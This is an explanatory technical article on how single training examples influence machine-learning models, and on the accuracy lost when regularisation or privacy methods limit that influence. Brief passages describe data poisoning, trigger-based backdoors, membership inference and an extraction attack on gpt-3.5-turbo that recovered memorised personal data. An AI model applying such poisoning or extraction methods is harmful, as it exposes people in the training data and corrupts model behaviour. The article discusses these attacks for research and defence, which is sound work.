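# Training models to depend less on individual examples, and what it costs in accuracy

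## How one training example can change a model

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from a collection of examples. A spam filter learns from emails that people have sorted into spam and not spam, and a language model learns from documents. Each labelled input or document is called a training example. Collections range from a few hundred examples to many billions. In a large collection, most examples probably have little effect on most predictions. But researchers have found cases where removing one person's record from the training data reversed a model's prediction about an unrelated person.

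Engineers can reduce this dependence in four main ways: regularisation (limiting how closely a model fits its data), noise, adversarial training (training on examples altered to cause errors) and more data. These methods can make a model less accurate, and many people think some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

### Where one example enters the sum

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. For an example z, the loss L(z, θ) measures how wrong the model's output is. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write this as

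$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

For a neural network nobody can solve this equation directly, so training proceeds in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters the opposite way. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, put a weight on each example, which shows exactly where one of them enters:

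$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \,\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta_t)$$

Here B is the batch at step t and η is the step size. In ordinary training every example's weight w is 1, and setting an example's weight to 0 deletes it.

Each of n training examples has a weight of only 1/n in the average loss, but its effect on the model can be much larger. The effect is larger when the model gets the example badly wrong, because the gradient is then large, and when few other examples limit movement in that gradient's direction. Koh and Liang show both effects in the formula for an example's influence on logistic regression, a simple classifier with no hidden layers. Least squares, an older statistical method, gives the extreme case. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, use it to fit a straight line to points along y = 2x,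 plus one stray point at x = 5, y = 1.2. The stray point tilts the line so far that it fits all the training points poorly. Moving that point further away moves the line further, without limit.

In neural networks, a training example can also change the model through its effect on later training steps. Once one step differs, the program computes the next gradient at slightly different parameters, so every later step differs too. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and two runs that start out almost the same can end at different ones.

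### Influence, memorisation and stability

The leave-one-out influence of a training example is the change in a model's output when someone removes that example and trains the model again. Hammoudeh and Lowd write it in terms of the loss on a test example:

$$I(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{test}};\theta)$$

The parameters with subscript −i come from training without example i. A positive value means the example helped, since the loss is higher without it.

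For classifiers it is often easier to work with the chance of a correct answer. Training involves random choices, so the same data can give different models, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, take the probability over those choices. The memorisation score is the influence of an example on the model's prediction for that same example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}\big(h(x_i)=y_i\big) - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}\big(h(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

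An example's memorisation score measures how much more likely a model is to predict that example's label if it trained on the example. If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "truck", a model that never trained on it will predict "cat", but a model that did may well predict "truck", so the score can be close to 1. An ordinary cat photograph scores close to 0 because the model can learn the label from other cat photographs. Feldman and Zhang argue that accurate models need to memorise some rare examples, so a high score is not always a defect.

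Stability is a bound on how much a learning algorithm's output can change when one training example changes. There are several versions. Leave-one-out stability, in the form that Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, give, limits the average change in loss on the removed example itself, for a training set of m examples:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_S\,\big|\,\ell(h_S,z_i)-\ell(h_{S\setminus i},z_i)\,\big| \le \epsilon(m)$$

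Differential privacy is far stricter. It guarantees that changing one training example alters the probability of any training outcome by at most a set amount. For all pairs of datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and every set Y of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr(A(S)\in Y) \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr(A(S')\in Y) + \delta$$

Small ε and δ mean strong protection. Differential privacy limits the effect of every example, whereas leave-one-out stability is an average, so a few examples can change the model a lot without noticeably affecting the average.

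### Why retraining is a poor measuring instrument

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every example in a training set of n examples takes n + 1 models if training has no randomness. With randomness, Feldman and Zhang calculate that measuring every memorisation score to within a standard deviation of 0.1 takes millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and estimated each example's influence by comparing the models trained with it to those trained without it. Every run therefore provides information about every example. However, the method estimates influence when training on random subsets, which is close to but not the same as influence when training on the full dataset.

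Even small experiments can take a lot of computing time. Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) used 100 hours of GPU time to retrain 4,500 fully connected networks for one comparison in *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*. A mathematical approximation of the same networks took 40 minutes.

The deeper problem is that random variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing one example. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) removed single images from tiny training sets, retrained from different random starting points, and tested whether the effect of each removal stood out from the variation between runs. With 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average p-value was 0.69, so the typical effect was indistinguishable from noise. Only rare pairs of training and test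 images showed a clear and consistent effect. Each image made up 0.2% of that training set, and the typical effect should be even harder to detect in a set of 50,000.

The order of the training data also matters. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, swapped the positions of two handwritten digits in the training order and changed nothing else. Common methods of estimating influence gave one digit a high score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

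Researchers account for the randomness of training in two ways. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats influence as a change in the whole distribution of models that a dataset can produce. An example may then matter because it makes results more variable, even if the average doesn't change. Panda and colleagues similarly count an example as influential if a statistical test can distinguish runs with it from runs without it. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that any remaining difference comes from the change to the data. Comparing many runs is more useful for choosing a training method, while fixing the randomness is more useful for finding out why a particular model rejected a particular loan application.

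### Influence functions

The usual way to avoid retraining is an approximation from statistics, the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning. They ask how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted very slightly more or less, and then extend that tiny shift to full removal. The predicted change in the loss on a test example is

$$L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{test}};\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

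The first gradient describes how sensitive the test loss is to each parameter, and the last factor is the pull of the training example on the parameters. Between them is the inverse of the Hessian H, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The sharper the curve, the more the other examples limit how far the parameters can move in that direction.

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Logistic regression with standard regularisation meets this assumption, and the method works for it. Koh and Liang retrained such a model after removing, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified digit, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Neural networks do not meet the assumption. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*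 (2020) reports estimates that are fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three causes. The formula describes a small adjustment to an already trained model, whereas retraining starts from scratch. Practitioners add a correction term to make H invertible, and this term holds the parameters near their old values. Engineers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead give a fairly good estimate of the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were. That estimate is good enough for finding mislabelled records, but it does not establish whether a model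 trained from scratch without the example would have decided differently.

Newer methods compute the derivative through the entire training run, which *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the metagradient. Ilyas and Engstrom used it, with the randomness fixed, to predict the losses of image classifiers trained without random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Each subset contained 500 images, so this result is about groups rather than single examples.

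The older approximations are still used for language models, with mixed results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the text containing a chosen grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence functions identified that text. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact.

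### What happened when one person left the data

Black and Fredrikson did the retraining directly, on models with no defence. They define the leave-one-out unfairness that a person x experiences as the largest change in the probability of any prediction k for x that removing any one training example i can cause:

$$\text{LUF}(h,S,x) = \max_{i,k}\,\big|\Pr(h_S(x)=k)-\Pr(h_{S\setminus i}(x)=k)\big|$$

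The definition measures only consistency, not correctness, so a model that makes the same wrong prediction every time scores zero. Black and Fredrikson prove that under differential privacy the score cannot exceed e^ε − 1 + δ, which is about 0.105 when ε = 0.1 and δ is negligible. This bound is useless once ε passes about 0.7, because it then exceeds 1, and no probability can change by more than that.

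The researchers trained networks on five datasets: German credit records, US census records, brain recordings, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces. For each dataset they trained a baseline model, then 100 more models (50 for faces), each with one randomly chosen example left out. All models in an experiment started from the same parameters, and the researchers switched off the random variation that graphics processors introduce, so any flipped prediction should come from the missing example. The face experiment is an exception, because its model judges whether two photographs show the same person, and the program kept forming random pairs during training. A repeat on a smaller set with fixed pairs showed similar behaviour at lower accuracy, which suggests that random pairing does not fully explain the result, though it may inflate the numbers.

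With the face model, 12% of predictions changed between training sets that differed in one image, while accuracy changed by less than 2%. In one case, the model matched two different people with confidence 0.84. When trained without one photograph of a third person, it gave the same match a confidence of 0.07.

The census model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. When Black and Fredrikson removed the training record of a 39-year-old man with an 11th-grade education who worked in the service industry, 603 predictions changed, about 2% of the dataset. One was for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree. The original model predicted with 0.87 confidence that she earned more than $50,000, but the model trained without the man's record predicted that she did not.

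In the same paper, a much larger share of the face predictions, about 77%, changed under at least one of the 50 removals. This is a worst case over 50 retrained models, and no single removal changed that many predictions. The corresponding figures were about 10% for the census data and 7% for the credit data. The paper's summaries of these results do not quite agree. The introduction gives "up to 7%" of data affected, and a later passage gives a range of 3% to 77%.

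Neither dataset size nor test accuracy consistently predicted the effect. The clothing dataset has 60,000 training examples and the credit dataset has 800, yet their shares of unstable predictions differed by less than one percentage point. The face model was more accurate than the credit and census models but far less stable. Because the comparison is across five quite different tasks, it does not show how adding data to the same task would affect stability.

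Every classifier has borderline cases, where small changes can alter the prediction. With linear models, few predictions changed on most datasets, and nearly all of those that did were borderline. With the neural networks, however, a substantial part of the unstable predictions on most datasets had confidence above 0.9, so borderline cases don't fully explain the instability.

A better objection is that some of the effect may have little to do with the man in the service industry. When Black and Fredrikson changed only the random seed, predictions flipped at broadly similar rates, so any small disturbance to training might have flipped the woman's result. Her prediction is arbitrary either way, but limiting each example's influence would not necessarily fix it.

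### Why the dependence matters

Security researchers worry about poisons, which are training examples that someone has planted or altered to change what a model does. Poisons can cause one particular error, or they can install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Developers who collect training data from the internet are exposed to poisoning because they cannot vouch for everyone who wrote the data.

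When a training example changes a model's behaviour, it can put privacy at risk, because an attacker can use that behaviour to guess whether the example was in the training data. This is called membership inference. If the data came from the patients of one clinic, a correct guess reveals that someone was a patient there. Ye and colleagues point out that the difference between a model's outputs with and without an example limits how accurate any such guess can be, if the attacker has only those outputs. They also reconstructed recognisable training images from this difference.

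A model's dependence on one training example can be unfair even when nobody attacks the model. US police need probable cause to make an arrest, and Black and Fredrikson argue that a face match is weak evidence if it depends on a stranger's photograph being in the training data. A lender who must explain a refusal has a similar difficulty if the decision depended partly on who else was in the data.

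### Four measurements, and why they disagree

Experiments on defences mostly report one of four things.

| Measurement | How researchers obtain it | Training examples involved |
|---|---|---|
| Changed predictions | Train with and without an example and count the test inputs whose predicted label differs | Usually one |
| Membership inference | Guess whether given examples were in the training data and score the guesses | One per guess |
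| Poison success rate | Plant poisons, train, and take the share of trials, or of triggered inputs, that give the intended wrong prediction | From one to many thousands |
| Certificate | Prove that a particular prediction cannot change under a stated number of changes to the training data | As many as the proof covers |

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untampered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. The accuracy loss from a defence is the number of percentage points by which it lowers clean accuracy, compared with the same model trained without it.

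A defence can improve one of the four and worsen another because they concern different parts of a model's behaviour. Membership inference usually examines the model's output on the example itself, and Ye and colleagues found that an example's trace is strongest on that example or very close to it. Changed predictions concern the model's outputs for everyone else. Black and Fredrikson construct a learning rule on three points in which removing a point never alters the error on that point, so the rule satisfies leave-one-out stability perfectly. Yet each point's prediction flips when a particular other point is removed. A defence that only reduced memorisation could leave such flips in place.

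A model can fail differential privacy even when removing any one training example would not change its prediction for any input that could actually occur. Suppose the model gives each input the label of its nearest training example, and the two classes form tight, well-separated clusters with at least two training examples in each. Removing one example doesn't change predictions within the clusters, but it can shift the boundary in the empty space between them, where an attacker may query the model.

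Adversarial training uses altered examples, which may imitate either attacks on the finished model's inputs or poisoned training data. Training with the first kind aims to keep predictions stable under small changes to the input, but in Black and Fredrikson's tests it usually increased the number of predictions that changed when one training example was removed.

Unlike the other measurements, certificates hold against every possible change up to the stated number, including attacks that nobody has tried. A prediction can be stable without having a certificate if the proof method is too weak to show it. A low poison success rate can overstate stability, because it covers only the attacks that somebody ran.

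Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a group of related training examples generally has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. So if 500 poisons succeed in half of all trials, dividing that rate by 500 does not estimate the effect of one. A defence that stops one poison may also fail against 500.

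## Why accurate models depend on rare examples

The main theoretical reason to expect a loss of accuracy is that some training examples resemble nothing else in the data. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, on many natural datasets, a model must memorise the labels of such examples to reach the best possible accuracy. If so, a defence that stops any single example from having much effect also stops the model from learning what only one example shows.

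### The long-tail argument

Photographs labelled "bird" show many species, from different angles, in foliage or against the sky. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups like these. A few are common and many are rare, which is what "long tail" means. Some of the rare subgroups will appear exactly once in a training set.

A model will probably do badly on a group it has never seen, and one example can help a lot. Getting a group right raises the model's accuracy by about that group's share of all inputs. If the group makes up one input in a billion, fitting its lone example is practically useless. But a single example isn't enough to tell how common its group is, so a training method that ignores lone examples to avoid memorising useless ones also misses the useful ones. When the tail is long, the groups with useful lone examples together make up a substantial share of all inputs,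 and the most accurate policy is to memorise every lone example.

Feldman illustrates this with an artificial two-class dataset. Half of the inputs come from groups with frequency 1/n and half from groups with frequency 1/n². A method given the frequency of each group could skip the very rare ones and lose almost no accuracy, but one that fits only half of its training data without that information loses more than 13 points.

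The theorem behind the argument puts a price on each lone example that the model gets wrong:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{lone examples misclassified}], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group. The chance of seeing a group exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1−α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the groups that appear once.

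Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed pattern in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are alone in their group, and each one that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the error rate, where n is the number of training examples. With ten equally common classes, a model that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 points above the best possible rate of about 15%. With two classes, the increase is 4 points, because guessing is right half the time.

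In this simple version, a group is a single input that can occur again. Real photographs don't recur, so Feldman extends the theorem to groups of similar inputs. This also requires assuming that a model tends to make the same prediction for a training example and for other inputs in its group. Feldman proves that this assumption holds for certain linear classifiers with many input features and argues that it probably holds for neural networks.

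### What it costs to ignore lone examples

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, and 5,000 of them are the only ones from their groups. Together these groups make up 10% of test inputs. If the model fits the lone examples, its accuracy on these groups is 80%, and if it doesn't, 30%. Refusing to fit them costs

$$0.10 \times (0.80 - 0.30) = 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points of clean accuracy. Each lone example contributes only a thousandth of a point, so nobody would notice the loss of any one of them in the overall accuracy. The loss becomes visible when a training method ignores all 5,000.

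Most defences limit the effect of an example without removing it. Under a strict form of stability, changing one training example cannot change the probability of any prediction by more than γ. Feldman shows that this also keeps every memorisation score at or below γ. If γ is 0.1, a lone example can raise accuracy on its group from 30% to at most 40%, and overall accuracy in this case falls by at least 4 points. The effects of several examples from one group can add up, but it takes at least five to raise accuracy on the group to 80%. So a defence of this kind sets a minimum size for the groups that a model can learn well, and it mostly reduces accuracy on whatever is rare in the data.

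These results all depend on the numbers assumed. If the groups with lone examples made up 1% of test inputs instead of 10%, ignoring the examples would lower accuracy by half a point. The loss would also be half a point if the model could already classify 75% of these groups' inputs correctly from what it had learned elsewhere. Feldman calculated the 7-point figure by assuming that the model can only guess.

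### A correction to the theorem

Feldman's formula for the accuracy lost by misclassifying a lone example, meaning the only training example from its group, does not hold in general. Assylbekov and Takhanov (2026) point out in *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* that it gives every lone example the same expected frequency, even though the rest of the data helps estimate that frequency. Suppose there are three groups and 32 training examples, 31 from one group and one from another. Counts this lopsided suggest that the lone example's group is very rare. For one set of possible frequencies, the formula overstates the lost accuracy by a factor of about 1,235.

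Assylbekov and Takhanov built this case to be extreme. Such samples are unlikely under the frequencies they chose, and both the predicted and the actual loss are tiny. In their simplest counterexample, the formula is off by less than half a percent.

Their corrected formula weights each mistake by the expected frequency of the group given the whole sample. This frequency is always above zero, so when labels are correct, misclassifying a training example always raises the expected error. The size of that increase on realistic long-tailed data is less certain than it seemed, because Assylbekov and Takhanov say that guarantees about long tails need further analysis. Feldman's figures of 4 and 7 points are best read as illustrations.

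### Removing the memorised images

The length of a real dataset's tail cannot be derived from a theorem. Feldman and Zhang tried to measure the tail's effect with their method of training on random subsets. They trained 4,000 models on subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits), 4,000 on subsets of CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

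About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. When the researchers removed these roughly 400,000 images and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. The difference is modest, but any difference in this direction is perhaps surprising, since the memorised images included many mislabelled and ambiguous pictures.

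The long-tail argument also predicts that a memorised example helps with a few test inputs from its own group and hardly any others. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class, where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images involved | Share of test set | Test images that depend on just one training image |
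|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Over 100 runs, average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in those pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Removing the training images therefore barely changed accuracy on the rest of the test set, as the theory predicts. The MNIST numbers are small because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

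Part of the effect comes from how people collected the data. When a training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by more than 0.4, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. CIFAR-100 has many such pairs, and memorising them would help less with new photographs. But in more than 80% of the influential pairs, the increase was below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different sets of photographs.

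Removing an image is also cruder than limiting its influence, because a model trained with a defence still sees the image and may learn general features from it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to testing a defence, by comparing image classifiers trained with and without a regulariser that blocks memorisation. The classifiers were trained on a version of ImageNet with deliberately few images in some classes. With the regulariser, the model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. In larger classes, accuracy sometimes improved, but not always. The 80-image threshold looks like the minimum group size in the worked example, although a milder defence might need far fewer images.

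Arpit and colleagues concluded in 2017 that learning doesn't require memorisation, because some kinds of regularisation made networks worse at fitting random labels while hardly affecting their accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they must have memorised many labels. Only two of the techniques left a noticeable share of the training labels unfitted, and with those two, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

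### Memorising irrelevant details

So far the model has only had to memorise labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which the model must also store most of the content of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of these tasks, every input is a list of d yes-or-no features. Each group has a few features with fixed values, and the rest are set by coin flips. The model has to classify each new input by group. A training method could identify the fixed features by comparing several examples from a group, but with only one example it cannot distinguish them from the random ones, so it has to store nearly all the features to recognise the next member.

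Brown and colleagues prove that when lone examples make up a constant share of the data, any method with close to the best possible accuracy satisfies

$$I(X; M \mid P) = \Omega(nd),$$

where X is the training data, M the trained model and P the true distribution of the data. The left side measures how much the model reveals about its particular training examples to someone who already knows P. The whole dataset holds about nd bits, so the model must retain a constant fraction of it, and this fraction consists of coin flips and other accidents of the sample. The proof covers every training method and every kind of model.

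An attacker may be able to extract this information. Brown and colleagues trained logistic regression and neural networks on artificial data of this kind, then tried to reconstruct the lone examples using only the models' answers to queries. On average, they recovered over 97% of the bits.

The proofs assume that groups are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption. The requirement also depends on the amount of data, because with enough examples per group, no group has only one.

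Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how fast the amount a model must memorise shrinks as it gets more examples. Suppose a training method has k examples from a cluster of points in d dimensions and must learn to recognise new members. If the points follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around a centre, the model has to store at least roughly d/k bits of information about those particular examples. A new member resembles each training example only slightly, so the model must store a lot about the examples to hold even a little information about the new member. More examples define the cluster more precisely, so the model can store less about each one.

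Simple methods come close to this lower bound when k is below about √d. So for these clusters, more data is the only way to reduce memorisation without losing accuracy. In the task with fixed features, the memorisation required falls much faster, by a factor of roughly four with each additional example, because any feature that differs between two members of a group cannot be fixed.

These results concern what a model stores, which matters most for privacy, and are less informative about whether one person's record changes another person's prediction. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) makes a related distinction for models that fit every training label, including wrong ones. All such models must store the same amount of information about the labels, but their excess error depends on how much of that information affects their predictions on new inputs. A model could therefore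 store a detailed record of one person's example that barely affects its predictions for anyone else.

### When memorising doesn't help

The long-tail argument is not a reason to fit a mislabelled example in a well-represented group, such as the cat photograph labelled "truck". The mistake can be detected from the group's other examples, and Feldman notes that memorising the wrong label can do harm. A lone example's label can't be checked this way, but as long as most labels are right, a model that fits all the lone examples will be more accurate than one that ignores them. If 20% of labels were replaced at random, ignoring the lone examples would still reduce accuracy by at least four-fifths as much as it would with perfect labels.

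Fitting wrong labels on lone examples is therefore a side effect of fitting correct ones, and has no benefit of its own. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, also notes that mislabelled examples look statistically the same during training as useful examples from rare groups. This is a problem for security because a poisoned example can look like a lone example too, and a training method that rejects it for that reason will also reject genuine rare examples. Outside information could reduce this loss, for instance if people checked the labels of the examples with the highest memorisation scores.

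How noisy the data is also matters. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, study linear models with at least as many parameters as training examples, and ask how closely the most accurate predictor fits its training data. In the simplest case, the true values and the noise both follow bell curves, with variances v and σ². The best predictor then has an average squared training error of

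$$\frac{\sigma^4}{v+\sigma^2}.$$

With v = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the best training error is about 0.009, less than a tenth of the noise variance. Any predictor that fits the training data less closely than this is less accurate on new data. With a noise variance of 10, the best training error is about 9.1, nine-tenths of the noise variance, so a predictor that fits the training data much more closely is less accurate on new data. For other distributions, Cheng and Barber find no simple rule for a range of intermediate noise levels. They also find that memorising is seldom necessary when the true pattern is known to be simple, for example when only a few features matter.

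Some of the claims that memorisation is necessary may also depend on the exact learning problem. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) revisits problems where earlier work had shown that accurate methods reveal most of their training data, and constructs compressed versions of those methods that don't memorise and have comparable generalisation error. In this branch of theory, generalisation error usually means the gap between training and test performance. A small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy, so the result weakens the case for necessity without refuting Feldman's argument. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the necessity results apply to more typical datasets.

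However, rare examples may be worth more than Feldman's model allows, because in that model an example only improves predictions on its own group. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that a model that memorises its training data can still handle new combinations of rare features that appeared only separately in that data.

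### Language models

Feldman and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to language models. A language model predicts the next piece of text from what comes before it. Passages with similar meanings tend to form clusters, and many of these clusters are rare, so the model has to recognise them from one or a few examples.

Language models memorise some of their training data. Feldman and colleagues cite an attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. From this attack, researchers estimated that at least 0.852% of the model's training data could be extracted. The extracted text included personal addresses and web links, which seem to have little to do with modelling language. But the attack doesn't show that the model had to memorise this text to be accurate. To test that, researchers would have to train similar language models with and without a limit on memorisation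 and compare their accuracy on rare subjects.

Feldman's calculations, which use the original formula, suggest that a larger training set reduces the accuracy lost by limiting memorisation, but by an amount that depends on what the extra data contains. With 5,000 groups in a Zipf distribution and ten classes, capping every memorisation score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points with 10,000 training examples and 1.5 points with 50,000. But if the number of groups also grows fivefold, to 25,000, the loss with 50,000 examples is still about 3.1 points. Likewise, more text reduces a language model's dependence on single documents much more if it mostly covers familiar subjects than if it keeps introducing new ones.

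## Regularisation: limiting how closely a model fits any one example

Regularisation stops a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could. If training can't pull the model far towards any one example, adding or removing that example can't change the model much. This should reduce accuracy on rare cases, according to the long-tail argument. But engineers also use regularisation to make models more accurate, so it can raise or lower overall accuracy.

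The most common form is a weight penalty, which adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the parameters. With a penalty of strength λ, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

With a penalty on large parameters, training makes a parameter large only if doing so lowers the average loss by more than the penalty adds. Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the parameters have less time to fit unusual examples. An input-gradient penalty adds to the loss whenever a small change to an input, such as a few altered pixels, would change the model's loss a lot. Backdoors depend on this sensitivity, because a small trigger has to reverse the prediction.

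### A limit on the effect of one example

The clearest guarantees are for kernel methods, an older family of models that compare each new input with the training examples. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the model's output, or score, is a weighted sum of these similarities. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved that a penalty makes such models uniformly stable. This means that removing any one training example can change the loss on any input by only a limited amount, whereas leave-one-out stability limits only an average. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss,

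$$\big|\ell(h_S,z)-\ell(h_{S\setminus i},z)\big| \;\le\; \frac{s^2 k}{2\lambda n}$$

Here s is the steepest rate at which the loss can change with the score, and k is the largest kernel value of any input with itself. The limit shrinks as λn grows, so ten times as much data lowers it as much as a penalty ten times as strong.

*Operator-valued Kernels for Learning from Functional Response Data* (2015) gives the proof. The penalty makes the training objective curve upwards at a rate of at least 2λ in every direction. One example contributes only 1/n of the average loss, so its pull on the model is at most s√k/n. That pull can move the lowest point of the objective by at most s√k/(2λn). The score of any input then changes by at most √k times that distance, and the loss by at most s times the change in score, which gives a limit of s²k/(2λn). Replacing an example means removing one and adding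 another, which doubles the limit to s²k/(λn), the form in *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008).

Suppose s and k are both 1 and there are 1,000 training examples. Removing one example can change a score by at most 0.5 when λ = 0.001, and by at most 0.05 when λ = 0.01. In the second case, removing one example cannot flip a prediction whose score is more than 0.05 from the decision boundary, so the bound is a certificate for that prediction. For 20 removals, the bound is about 20 times as large, so far fewer predictions would have a certificate.

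Predictions close to the boundary can still flip, however strong the penalty. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013) shows that no useful uniform limit can hold for the predicted class itself unless the method always gives the same answer, because for some training sets, changing one example is enough to switch the prediction. The bound also describes the worst case, and most removals have much less effect. *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability* (2020) therefore uses a limit that depends on the removed example and the test input.

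### What happens to an isolated example

Kernel ridge regression, which uses the squared error as its loss, shows how strongly a penalty acts on a single example. If K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples and y is the list of labels, the weights a solve

$$(K + n\lambda I)\,a = y$$

Take an example that has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0 with every other example. Its weight then depends only on its own label, and the model's output at that example is

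$$\frac{y}{1+n\lambda}$$

With 1,000 examples and λ = 0.001, the model's prediction for the isolated example is 0.50 times its label. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.09 times the label. This fraction depends on the number of examples and the penalty, not on whether the label is correct, so regularisation reduces the model's fit to an accurate record of a rare disease as much as its fit to a poisoned example.

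An isolated example with a score of only 0.09 may still get the right prediction if the other examples don't push its score towards the opposite label. Usually the others do contribute something. Provided the example is not very similar to them, it then moves the score from where they put it towards its own label, by roughly the same fraction of the distance as when they contribute nothing. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the other examples give a score of −0.3, and the isolated example has the label +1. With λ = 0.001 the score rises to 0.35 and the prediction flips. With λ = 0.01 it rises only to −0.18 and the prediction stays negative. The stronger penalty therefore keeps a poisoned example from flipping the prediction, but it also makes the model get a correctly labelled rare case wrong.

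*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) found that in ordinary linear regression, an example's effect on the fitted model is proportional to the model's prediction error on that example when trained without it, and to the square root of the example's leverage, which measures how unusual its input is.

The protection weakens quickly when several poisons work together. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses m copies of a poison in the same kernel model. With a kernel value of 1, the model fits them to a fraction

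$$\frac{m}{n\lambda+m}$$

of their label. With 1,000 examples and λ = 0.01, this is 0.09 for one poison, 0.50 for ten and 0.91 for a hundred. Honest groups follow the same rule, so a group needs nλ similar examples before the model fits it halfway. This is the ridge version of the minimum group size that Feldman's argument predicts.

### Stopping early

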